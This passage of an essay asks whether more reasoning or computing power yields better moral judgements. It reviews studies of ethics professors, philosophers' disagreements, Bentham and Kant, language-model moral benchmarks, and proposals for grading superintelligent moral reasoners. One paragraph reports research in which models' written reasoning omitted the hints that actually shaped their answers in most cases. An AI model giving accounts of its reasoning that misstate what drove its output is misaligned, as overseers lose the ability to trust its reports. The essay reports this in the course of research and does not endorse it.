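| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Think regularly donating blood is good | 84% | 80% | 72% |
| Had donated blood since the start of 2008, if eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Share of income a typical professor should give to charity (average, leaving out zeros) | 5.9% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
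| Share of income they gave in 2008 (average, leaving out zeros) | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |

Ethicists had more demanding views than other professors on all three subjects, but they behaved much the same. They were more likely to report eating no mammal meat (27%, compared with 13% of professors outside philosophy), though the difference in what they had eaten the previous evening was small enough to be chance. The researchers also sent the professors up to three emails that appeared to come from students, and each group answered slightly under two-thirds of them on average.

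People's conduct is weak evidence of how accurate their moral judgements are, because they can judge correctly and then fail to act. More ethicists than other professors thought eating meat was bad. If they are right, this would be a success for moral reflection, but if they are wrong, their training has led more of them into a mistake. Training may have had little to do with it, since people who already worry about animals may be more likely to become ethicists. Gender also made a large difference. Among ethicists, 78% of women and 50% of men thought eating meat was bad.

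In *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (2019), Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and found partly the same pattern. Ethicists and other philosophers had more lenient views on some issues, so stricter views may not be a general result of studying ethics. Vegetarianism was an exception, as ethicists held stricter views on it and reported living up to them. *Why do ethicists eat their greens?* (2020) considers a dozen psychological explanations for this exception.

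### Using numbers to defend a side

People may use greater ability to defend what they already believe. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They gave about 1,100 American adults a problem with a right answer, so they could measure accuracy directly.

In the problem, people judge from a set of figures whether a treatment works. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 200 patients use a skin cream and 150 of them get better, while 100 patients don't use it and 85 of them get better. The cream seems to do harm, because 75% of the users improved, compared with 85% of the others. Many people instead compare 150 with 85 and conclude that the cream works. When the problem was about a rash, people who were good with numbers solved it more often than those who weren't. When the same figures were about whether a gun ban had reduced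 crime, the answers became less accurate and split along political lines, and the split was wider among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that these people used their skill selectively, to reach the answer that suited their politics.

If that finding is right, more ability could make disputes worse even over empirical premises. But it has not held up well. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists four teams that did not find the effect and a more recent study that took account of concerns about the earlier replications. The more recent study, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro and colleagues, 2023), used a large sample designed to represent the American population. The original pattern might not have shown bias either. Someone with good reason to think gun bans work may sensibly check a surprising table more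 carefully than an expected one, and a numerate person is more likely to find a problem when she checks.

### Philosophers still disagree

If training brought people closer to the moral truth, it should also make them agree more. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of 1,785 philosophers, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. 37% favoured virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism as accounts of what makes acts right, and some favoured more than one. If at most one of these theories is right, no more than 37% favoured it. Parfit would have objected that some versions of the theories agree.

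Schwitzgebel and Rust asked a sample of philosophers, about half of them ethicists, which ethical theory they favoured, and let them answer "no settled position". That was the most common answer, at 31%, followed by virtue ethics at 29%, deontology at 23% and consequentialism at 14%.

Surveys like these make ethics look more divided than it is, because they leave out settled questions, such as whether slavery is wrong, and practical questions on which supporters of all three theories agree. But the claim about computing power concerns contested judgements, and philosophers still disagree about some of the most basic of these after long study.

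### Bentham and his contemporaries

A more hopeful argument is that some careful reasoners reached moral views long before most other people did. The usual example is Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism. In about 1785, when England still hanged men for having sex with each other, he wrote an essay arguing that the law should not punish them. In 1789 he argued that the treatment of animals should depend on whether they can suffer. He also opposed slavery and thought women had a good claim to the vote. If careful reasoning let him anticipate so much later opinion, a better reasoner might anticipate views that most people have yet to reach.

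Bentham's success could partly reflect influence rather than foresight, since his followers helped bring about later reforms. This explanation doesn't fit his essay on sex between men, which remained unpublished for well over a century.

However, Immanuel Kant was writing at the same time as Bentham, and few philosophers would call him the weaker reasoner. In 1797 he condemned sex between men as unnatural and denied that women could be active citizens. He held that cruelty to animals is wrong because it dulls people's sympathy for each other, not because people owe anything to animals. Gottlob Frege, who did as much as anyone to create modern logic, wrote in his diary in 1924 that Jews in Germany should lose their political rights. Benjamin Lay, by contrast, had little formal schooling and worked as a shepherd, glove-maker and sailor. He published a book denouncing slavery in the 1730s, about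 fifty years before Bentham's essay, and refused to eat meat.

Bentham's advantage over Kant probably came from his premise that pleasure and pain are all that ultimately matter, and his willingness to apply it where it gave unpopular results, rather than from being able to do more reasoning. His argument about sex between men is short. He asked whom it harmed, found nobody, and concluded that it should be legal. A computer could help apply a premise consistently, but it would still need a source for the premise.

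Bentham also had ideas that his admirers seldom mention. In the 1790s he proposed that a private company run hundreds of workhouses and make the poor work there to pay for their keep. A record of successes alone can easily mislead. Suppose that 200 careful reasoners of his day each held 10 unconventional opinions, and that 100 of these 2,000 opinions, or 5%, later became widely accepted. A historian could fill a book with those hundred successes. But if careless people's unconventional opinions caught on at the same rate, careful reasoning would have had no advantage. A fair test would have to list everyone's opinions, whether or not they caught on.

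### Beyond the human range

All of this evidence comes from people, whose brains are much alike. The comparison group in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's later study consisted of academics with graduate degrees, so the experiment tested philosophical training more than intelligence. The difference between an average person and Kant may be tiny compared with the difference between Kant and the superintelligence Bostrom describes. A link between intelligence and moral judgement that is too weak to detect among people could therefore still matter for a superintelligence.

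The gap in intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is much bigger than the gap between people. Chimpanzees comfort each other and share food, but as far as anyone knows, they don't ask whether their treatment of strangers is justified. So a large increase in intelligence may have made moral reasoning possible. But humans also have language and several thousand years of written argument to build on, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is due to intelligence.

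A machine need not share some human weaknesses. Order effects arise partly because a person can't forget the case she has just read. A program could start afresh with every case, or try all 3,628,800 orders of ten cases and combine the results. Either method would make its verdicts stable, but somebody would have to choose between them, and the choice could matter. On a scale where 1 is extremely good, 4 is neutral and 7 is extremely bad, participants in the later study rated diverting the trolley 3.2 on average when they read about it first, and 4.2 when they had already read about a more direct killing. A program that starts afresh would be like the first group and approve of the diversion. But the second group could compare the diversion with a similar case, which is normally part of thinking carefully about ethics.

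Poor memory and lack of time don't so easily explain why philosophers disagree about basic theories, since they can reread every argument and take decades over it. Perhaps the decisive arguments are too difficult for any human to find, in which case a far more capable machine might find them. Or perhaps philosophers disagree because they start from different values, in which case the machine's conclusions would depend on its own starting values. It would help to know whether philosophers who do best on reasoning tests also agree more with each other about ethics. Byrd's result shows only that their views differ from those of philosophers who do worse.

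## How do the moral judgements of language models change with size and reasoning time?

Language models differ in size by a factor of thousands, while human brains differ little in computing power. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a larger model generally carries out more operations for each word it writes. A model also carries out more operations when it reasons in writing before it answers. Researchers can vary both the size and the amount of reasoning and see how the model's moral judgements change. Each study has to use a substitute for accuracy, and the results depend on which substitute it uses.

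### Closer to the average person

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. They include versions of GPT, Claude, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek. Some models appear twice, once with extended reasoning and once without.

The dilemmas come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. A self-driving car is about to crash and can save only one of two groups. The scenarios vary nine factors:

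- the characters' age, gender, fitness, social status and species (human or pet)
- how many characters are in each group
- whether they are passengers or pedestrians
- whether the pedestrians are crossing legally
- whether the car has to swerve to save them

Most models judged 10,000 scenarios. Those using extended reasoning judged 5,000 because they were slower.

Takemoto calculated how much each factor changed a group's chance of being saved, averaged over everything else. If a model saves high-status characters 65% of the time and low-status ones 35% of the time, the effect of status is 0.3. This gives nine numbers for each model and nine for the average human participant. The distance *D* between the two sets is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, so a model with *D* = 0 would match the human average on every factor.

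The distance from the human average fell as models grew, roughly in proportion to *S*<sup>−0.10</sup>, where *S* is the number of parameters. Since 10<sup>−0.10</sup> is about 0.79, a model ten times larger is typically 21% closer to the human average. Halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounted for half of the variation between models (*R*² = 0.50, measured on logarithmic scales), and larger models differed less from each other.

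The companies behind GPT and Claude don't publish parameter counts, so Takemoto used estimates from a paper about detecting errors in medical notes. Some of those models may be misplaced on the curve. But the distance also tended to fall as models got larger within the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, whose developers publish parameter counts.

Extended reasoning also brought models closer to the human average, but mainly the small ones. According to Takemoto's fitted equation, it cuts the distance to that average by about 30% in a model with 1 billion parameters, 20% at 10 billion and 9% at 100 billion. The benefit disappears at roughly 550 billion, though 75 configurations are too few to locate that point precisely. Takemoto suggests that size may already give very large models much of what reasoning adds.

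### What a smaller distance means

The average participant in the Moral Machine preferred to save more lives rather than fewer, executives rather than homeless people, and fit people rather than large ones. Many people think that neither status nor fitness should decide who lives, and a model whose judgements match that view will be further from the human average.

The table shows this with invented figures for three of the nine factors.

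| | Larger group | Higher status | Fitter | Distance from the average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Model that ignores status and fitness | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Model that counts all three | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Model that chooses at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |

The model that copies the preference for high status scores better, even though it gives less weight to the number of lives. Takemoto acknowledges that the distance measures similarity to these particular preferences, mostly those of people in Western countries, not agreement with any universal moral standard.

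An average may also not reflect any individual's judgements. If half of the participants always saved the higher-status group and the other half ignored status, the average effect would be 0.5. A model at 0.5 would match the average perfectly while following neither policy. An earlier study, *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024), found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 mostly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but tended to apply them more rigidly. A person who strictly follows one rule could be just as far from the average as these models.

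The last row of the table suggests another explanation for part of the trend. A very small model may not follow the question well, so its answers will be close to random and its distance large. As models grow and learn to do the task, the distance will fall even if their values don't improve. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers to such dilemmas could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". It concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld. If larger models are less affected by labels, some of the improvement in Takemoto's study comes from reading the question better.

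### Further from the average American

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found what looks like the opposite trend. He gave 21 models from six companies 116 short descriptions of bad or odd behaviour and asked them to rate how wrong each was from 0 to 4. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to newer models such as GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3. He compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans.

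The descriptions come from moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop. It sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Laughing at an amputee violates care, for example, and an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year violates loyalty. On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as worse than the Americans did, and violations of the other three as less bad. The gap was widest for loyalty. At almost every company, the larger and more capable models gave ratings further from the Americans' than the smaller and older ones did.

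This result is less secure than Takemoto's. Kirgis reads the trend off a chart that compresses the ratings into two dimensions, and he does not estimate how much the distance grows with size. He calls his findings preliminary because he used a small set of questions and a small sample of model responses.

The two findings can both be true. A model might come to weigh the number of lives much as people do but give less weight than they do to loyalty to an employer. Takemoto compared models with online volunteers from around the world, while Kirgis compared them with a sample of Americans. Takemoto's trend also starts with models of fewer than a billion parameters, and Kirgis tested none that small. Models may move towards the human average as they learn to do the task, then away from it as differences in the values their makers trained into them begin to affect their answers. The simplest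 way to find out would be to give both tests to the same series of models, which nobody has done.

Neither trend shows whether accuracy is rising or falling, since a judgement can be far from average opinion and still be right. In 1785, Bentham's view on punishing sex between men would have been far from the average Englishman's. Readers will see Kirgis's trend as progress or decline depending on whether they think loyalty and authority matter less or more than most Americans believe.

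In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict of human annotators in 88% to 89% of cases, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other, but the models and the annotators gave different moral grounds. The study also compared two sizes of Google's Gemma, with 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. Both agreed with the majority 88% of the time on questions about virtue, but on questions about utilitarianism the smaller model agreed only about half the time, far less often than the larger one.

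### Do larger models give better reasons?

Researchers can grade the reasoning behind models' verdicts instead of comparing the verdicts themselves. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, and 53 people with training in moral philosophy wrote criteria for good reasoning about each one. The 23,018 criteria have weights from −3 for something very harmful to +3 for something essential. A criterion might require the reasoning to mention a particular person's interests or to explain why one consideration outweighs another. A language model checked whether each answer met the criteria.

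The criteria are meant to allow for different conclusions. To test this, experts wrote arguments for opposite sides of 30 dilemmas. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So a well-argued answer can get a high mark whichever side it takes, even if that side is wrong.

The largest model in a family was rarely the best. The table shows how often the models' written reasoning met the criteria for weighing considerations against each other.

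| Family | Largest model tested | Middle model | Smallest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.5% | 53.0% | 50.6% |
| Claude 4 | 43.3% | – | 51.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 26.9% | 33.2% | 28.4% |
| gpt-oss | 47.0% | – | 54.5% |
| Qwen3 | 65.1% | – | 64.7% |

In each of the five families, a smaller model had the highest overall score. One likely reason is that small models write out more of their reasoning, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion, whereas a large model may do some of the same reasoning without writing it down. For the closed models, the graders also saw mostly summaries of the reasoning.

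The researchers therefore calculated a second score, which divides the first by the length of the reasoning. On this score, the largest model came first in every family except Gemini 2.5. But dividing by length heavily penalizes long reasoning. Reasoning that scores 70 in 2,000 characters gets 35 per 1,000 characters, so it ranks below reasoning that scores 40 in 1,000. Whether larger models reason better about ethics therefore depends on how much brevity should count, which can't be determined from the dilemmas.

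Scores on MoReBench also had almost no correlation with scores in mathematics, programming or general knowledge. With only 14 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that is better at mathematics is also better at ethics.

A smaller set of 150 dilemmas specified which moral theory the models should use. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would work in a similar way, since it takes its values from somebody else. The models met 66% of the criteria on average when reasoning as Kantians and 65% as utilitarians, but only 58% as Aristotelian virtue ethicists. Qwen3-235B scored highest on virtue ethics, at 75%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 28%. Better models could clearly improve this kind of conditional accuracy, but a high score would give no reason to prefer Aristotle to Kant.

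### More time on the same question

Large and small models differ in their training as well as their size, which makes them hard to compare. Switching reasoning on and off in a single model avoids this problem. Madur did this in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), using five models and 100 scenarios, including trolley problems, harmless taboos, torture in an emergency and gene editing of embryos. Each model answered every scenario three times with reasoning on and three times with it off, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word.

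| Model | Average reasoning tokens per answer | Verdicts that changed | Ethical theory cited that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Reasoning changed few verdicts. In every model, it more often changed the moral theory cited in support, such as utilitarianism or deontology. Models that reasoned longer tended to change more verdicts, although GPT-5.5 changed more than Gemini while using far fewer tokens. The tests also used light reasoning settings. Claude's 33 tokens are about two sentences, and Gemini's "instant" mode still did minimal reasoning.

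The most important scenarios here are the 21, out of 100, on which the models disagreed when they answered instantly. On these, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed without reasoning, and 6.7 agreed with it. Agreement rose on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven. This looks like a small step towards convergence, but Madur warns that it would not be statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons in the study.

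Madur chose the 21 scenarios because the models disagreed about them in instant mode. Some of that disagreement was probably chance, so agreement would tend to rise when the models answered again, even if reasoning did nothing. For the same reason, agreement would tend to fall on the 79 scenarios where the models had been unanimous, and it did, with one model dissenting on four of them. Over all 100 scenarios, agreement rose only from 0.78 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

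Reasoning seemed to make some models more consistent. Madur included ten dilemmas in three versions that differed only in a personal detail such as race, religion or occupation. Without reasoning, DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts on three of the ten, and GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 on two each. With reasoning, each model was inconsistent on only one. The numbers are tiny. But the doctor made the same kind of error when she weighted waiting time differently for men and women, and extra computation should be good at removing it.

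### Kidneys again

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested how models allocate a kidney. Two patients need it and differ only in that one has drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs, which may have contributed to the illness. The study covered 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning.

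In the human study that supplied the scenarios, 68% of participants gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit, 3% gave it to the other patient, and the rest chose at random. Most models chose at random nearly every time. Models with reasoning switched on favoured the patient without the habit in 9% of cases, and those without reasoning did so in 25%. Some of that difference may come from which models were in each group. Llama 4 Scout, for instance, almost always chose the patient without the habit, which raised the average for models without reasoning.

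People rated the patient's responsibility for his behaviour at an average of 4.42 out of 5, and models rated it at 4.43. But models gave 5.6 on a seven-point scale to the statement that it would be unfair to decide on that basis, while people gave it 3.9. In five of the seven model families, reasoning raised the responsibility ratings, which brought them closer to people's. Reasoning did not bring the models' allocations any closer to people's.

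The models would mostly draw lots, like the third doctor in the opening example. Whether people think this is right will depend on whether they think past behaviour should affect who gets an organ. Ethicists disagree about that, so Hosseini and colleagues take no side.

The models' ratings also depended more than people's on what the patient could have known. If he had no way of learning that his habit was dangerous, the models rated him much less responsible, while people's ratings hardly changed. Many philosophers would say the models judged better than people here, since unavoidable ignorance is usually an excuse, but the difference would lower the models' score on a measure of similarity to people.

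The reasoning a model writes out may not be what produced its verdict. Hosseini and colleagues read models' reasoning and found that it usually acknowledged the patient's responsibility before setting it aside in the name of fairness. However, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites experiments in which models mentioned the hints that had influenced their answers less than half the time. The paper also tested whether models' cognitive biases shrank as the models reasoned for longer, as they should if the extra text worked like careful human thought. The results cast doubt on that comparison, although the questions were not specifically moral ones.

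Newer models have had less testing. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports October 2026 tests of Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, in which the models played human respondents and rated a person's motives and character. Opus 5.5 reasoned at a low setting and the other three answered without reasoning, so the tests don't show how longer reasoning affects these models' contested judgements.

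### Computing power or training?

A language model first learns to predict a huge amount of text. Its developer then trains it further, partly by rewarding answers that people approve of. Both stages can change its moral judgements without changing its size.

The best evidence for this comes from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). It compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good. The models were more altruistic than people in the conflicts. In the dilemmas, they were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule.

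The models also tended to answer "no". A model with this bias might say no when someone asks whether to report a colleague, then contradict itself by saying no when the same person asks whether to keep quiet about him. People did not show this bias. The models still showed it when the researchers rewrote the dilemmas and when they used everyday ones from the internet forum Reddit.

Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One was trained only to predict text, one was trained further as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, was trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases towards inaction and towards "no". A lack of computing power can't explain this, since all three versions are built on the same model. In Dolan's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (2025), Maier blames the biases on the effort to make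 the model behave as its developer and users thought a good chatbot should. In this case, training on approval seems to have made the judgements less consistent.

The four main models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent. When Madur reworded ten dilemmas, each of the five 2026-era systems gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine. But ten pairs is a small sample, and rewording a question is an easier test than reversing what "yes" means.

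Size is harder to separate from training data. Larger models have usually learned from more text, which contains more human opinions about right and wrong, so they should get better at reproducing those opinions. Takemoto's trend may therefore show that scale improves the prediction of what people would say. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train models of many sizes on the same text and then give them identical further training. Takemoto considers such an experiment impractical at the scale of current models, and most developers keep their training data secret. Takemoto found no sign that newer models did better than older ones of the same size, which might have revealed the influence of better training. But 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so a trend had little time to appear.

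Parameter counts are also an imperfect measure of computing power. The version of Qwen3.5 that Madur tested has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion of them for each token. A smaller model that uses all its parameters could use more computation per token.

Kirgis found that models from the same company tended to give similar ratings. This suggests that computing power isn't the main influence and that each company's choices of data and training matter a good deal. He suspects the similarity comes from the later stage of training but can't rule out the earlier one. Developers reward honesty, for example, and many of the loyalty cases involve a conflict with honesty, which might explain why models give loyalty so little weight.

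How a model uses its extra operations also matters. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studied models that sometimes act against their own stated moral judgement. Before acting, some wrote about what was at stake, while others used the same allowance of tokens to restate the situation without evaluating it. In both OLMo-3 and Llama 3.1, writing about the stakes brought the action closer to the model's own judgement than restating did. This would be an improvement only if the judgement was sound.

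Hosseini and colleagues argue that training on approval can't fully explain why models choose to allocate the kidney by lottery. If the models were merely avoiding controversy, they wouldn't need to call the alternative unfair, and longer reasoning might be expected to make them choose the lottery less often. This is good evidence that the choice is more than a reflex. But training can also instil a principle, and a model that has learned to treat equal chances as fair will still reason from that principle after ten thousand more tokens.

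## How could anyone tell that a more powerful system had judged better?

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that commentators took for a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and experts came to see the move as one of its best. Now suppose a very powerful machine gives the hospital a value of *w* below zero, which means that years of waiting should count *against* a patient. The doctors who set *w* at 0.5 and at 2 both find this absurd. The machine may be right for a reason they missed, or it may be wrong. The hospital will learn how long the patient lived, but no later event will show whether his wait should have counted against him.

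How much the doctors should trust a surprising verdict depends on how reliable the machine is. Suppose the doctors answer 90% of yes-or-no questions of this kind correctly, and the machine's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. If the machine is right 95% of the time, then it is right in 68% of the cases where it contradicts them. If it is right 80% of the time, it is right in only 31% of those cases. The hospital could estimate both success rates for diagnoses from old cases, but it can't do this for *w* because it has no correct answers to check against.

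The doctors can still check parts of the machine's reasoning by testing its forecasts and looking for contradictions in its verdicts. Its evaluative premises are harder to check.

### Philosophers as graders

In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), a guest post for Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The blogger thinks even systems that fell short would probably get closer than humans do, and discusses two ways of building such systems.

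In the "escalating ladder" plan, philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, not on whether they reach the conclusions the philosophers favour. Developers use the grades to improve the systems, and each improved generation then grades the next. The plan assumes that graders can recognise better philosophy than they can produce, just as many people who could never have written Parfit's books can see that they are good.

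A reader commenting on Forethought's site asked why anyone should believe this assumption. It holds in mathematics, where checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. A philosopher can also check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but the two doctors disagree about a premise, and each can argue validly from their own figure. When experts wrote arguments for opposite sides of the MoReBench dilemmas, the two sets scored almost the same.

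Bentham's Bulldog accepts that an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers, in which case becoming a better philosopher could lead to several different moral theories. He replies that enough competence in biology lets people see that the theory of evolution is true, so enough competence in philosophy may let them see which moral theories are true. But biologists also had fossils and the anatomy of living species to study, so the comparison works only if something plays a similar role in ethics.

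The graders' faults could also carry over to more powerful systems. Earlier experiments showed that philosophers' verdicts shift with the order and wording of the cases, and philosophers also contradict each other. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that an early system, MedEthEx, learned from one medical ethicist's verdicts and so at best approximated that ethicist. Grading the reasoning instead of the verdict reduces this problem, but graders still have to decide which considerations a good answer should mention.

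Graders also can't ignore verdicts completely. The post allows them to treat a sufficiently wrong answer as a sign of bad reasoning, as they would if a system concluded that the Earth was flat. *Token and Taboo* gives the example of America in 1850, where it was taboo to say that interracial relationships weren't wrong. A grader of that time might have treated this opinion as proof that a system's reasoning had failed.

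Small faults can add up over many generations. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing on sound standards, and later graders never repair a fault, the standards have about a 60% chance of still being sound after ten generations. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be surprising if graders' ability to recognise better work stopped abruptly at some level. But it could fade gradually, and graders might not notice.

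Systems can also learn to argue well without judging consistently. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), language models defended their moral reasoning capably against critical questions, even though they had failed tests of whether their verdicts were coherent. If graders rewarded only good arguments, they could select for systems that are good at defending whatever they say. Graders could partly prevent this by also testing whether the verdicts stay the same when the wording changes.

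### Methods that work elsewhere

Bentham's Bulldog finds a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman more promising. Developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways. One might rely heavily on intuitions about cases, while another might give more weight to simple theories, even when they fit the data less well. Researchers would test which system did best on questions with checkable answers in areas such as mathematics, physics and forecasting. They would then ask that system the moral questions.

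This assumes that the best way to reason about checkable questions is also the best way to reason about uncheckable ones. That must be partly true, since a system that ignores objections or misjudges probabilities will do badly at both. But a preference for simple theories could help in physics and mislead in ethics, if morality consists of several independent duties. The post concedes that the right methods may differ between the two areas, and that reasoning may not lead to the right moral view without the right starting intuitions.

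Two systems might also forecast equally well but disagree about *w*. Suppose one relies on intuitions about particular patients and sets *w* at 2, while the other relies on general principles and sets it at 0.5. None of the forecasts depended on a moral intuition, so their accuracy doesn't show whether to rely on the intuitions or the principles. There is a little evidence from present-day models that skill at other tasks is a poor guide to moral reasoning. Their MoReBench scores had almost no correlation with their scores in mathematics or programming, though the study covered only 14 models.

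Bentham's Bulldog replies that if success in checkable areas cannot assure us that a system is right about ethics, it is hard to see what could. That may be true, but the best available test could still be a poor one. The post also suggests that a superintelligence would have better intuitions because it would lack common human biases. For example, people often neglect the size of a problem because they can't picture it. Lacking that bias would be an advantage wherever size matters, but it doesn't help the doctors, who can easily picture seven years.

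In the comments on Forethought's site, a reader argued that researchers should adjust for the differences between checkable and uncheckable questions instead of simply extrapolating. A reply proposed also testing the systems on moral cases where people are already confident of the answer. This would rule out a system that approved of slavery, but it would not settle *w*, since both doctors' figures fit the cases they agree on. The reader also wanted to ask whether a system's basic rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves. That is sensible, but the test would again depend on human philosophers to judge what is plausible.

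### When many systems agree

Bentham's Bulldog suggests building systems in several ways and trusting them where they agree. The mathematics behind this idea goes back to a theorem about majority votes that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem applies when a question has two possible answers, one of them right, each judge has the same chance of choosing correctly, and the judges' errors are independent.

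With three judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6<sup>3</sup> + 3 × 0.6<sup>2</sup> × 0.4 = 0.648

If each judge is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right about 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2%.

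With 101 judges, a typical vote splits about 61 to 40 whether each judge is right 60% of the time or only 40%. The majority is usually right in the first case and wrong in the second, but an onlooker can't tell from the count which case it is. On many contested questions, the judges might well be worse than chance. If 101 educated men in Aristotle's Athens had voted on whether some people are slaves by nature, adding voters would probably have made the wrong answer more certain to win.

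Language models are also far from independent, because their developers train them on much of the same text. Suppose that text suggests an answer that is right 60% of the time. On each question, each system has some chance of repeating that answer, and otherwise judges independently and is right 60% of the time. Each system is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right much less often than it would be if the systems were fully independent.

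| Chance that a system repeats the shared answer | Chance that the majority of 101 systems is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 74% |
| 50% | 60% |

At 50%, adding a hundred systems to the first barely improves accuracy. At 20%, adding still more systems reduces it. When the shared answer is wrong, each system has only a 48% chance of being right, so a larger vote is more likely to produce a wrong majority. With 10,001 systems, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

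Takemoto found that larger models differed less from each other in the car-crash dilemmas. They may have been approaching the truth, or they may have all learned the same opinions more thoroughly. Bentham's Bulldog expects AI systems to pick up human intuitions from their training data, which helps to answer the worry that a machine without feelings could not see why pain is bad. But agreement between systems is weaker evidence that they are right the more their intuitions come from the same people.

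Researchers could make the judges more independent by training them on different texts. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans mentions the possibility of training models only on old Western texts or only on old Chinese ones and examining the effects. If two such models reached the same unpopular moral conclusion, their agreement would be stronger evidence for it than agreement between two chatbots trained on the modern internet. But both models would still have learned from authors with the same evolved feelings, so they could both repeat an error that all humans share.

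### Asking people whether the advice is good

Developers can also ask people to rate a system's moral advice. In Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues' *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), 299 American adults compared moral evaluations written by GPT-4 and by people, without knowing which were which, and tended to rate GPT-4's more highly. However, undergraduates wrote the human evaluations, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that GPT-4's style explains its high ratings.

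Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o with a stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. On average, they found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

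These raters had no special training and might have missed subtle faults. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) therefore included a panel of 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. The study used 20 of Appiah's columns published after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have learned his answers, and gave the model an example of his writing to make the styles similar. Raters who did not know the source found Appiah's and GPT-4's advice about equally useful. When experts had to choose between them, they preferred GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time, which is close enough to 50% that the difference could be due to chance.

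People's attitudes to the adviser also affected their choices. In a further experiment by Meincke and colleagues, 73% of participants' choices favoured a human expert before they had seen any advice. Among those who saw both pieces of advice, 53% favoured the human's when the sources were labelled and 46% when they were not.

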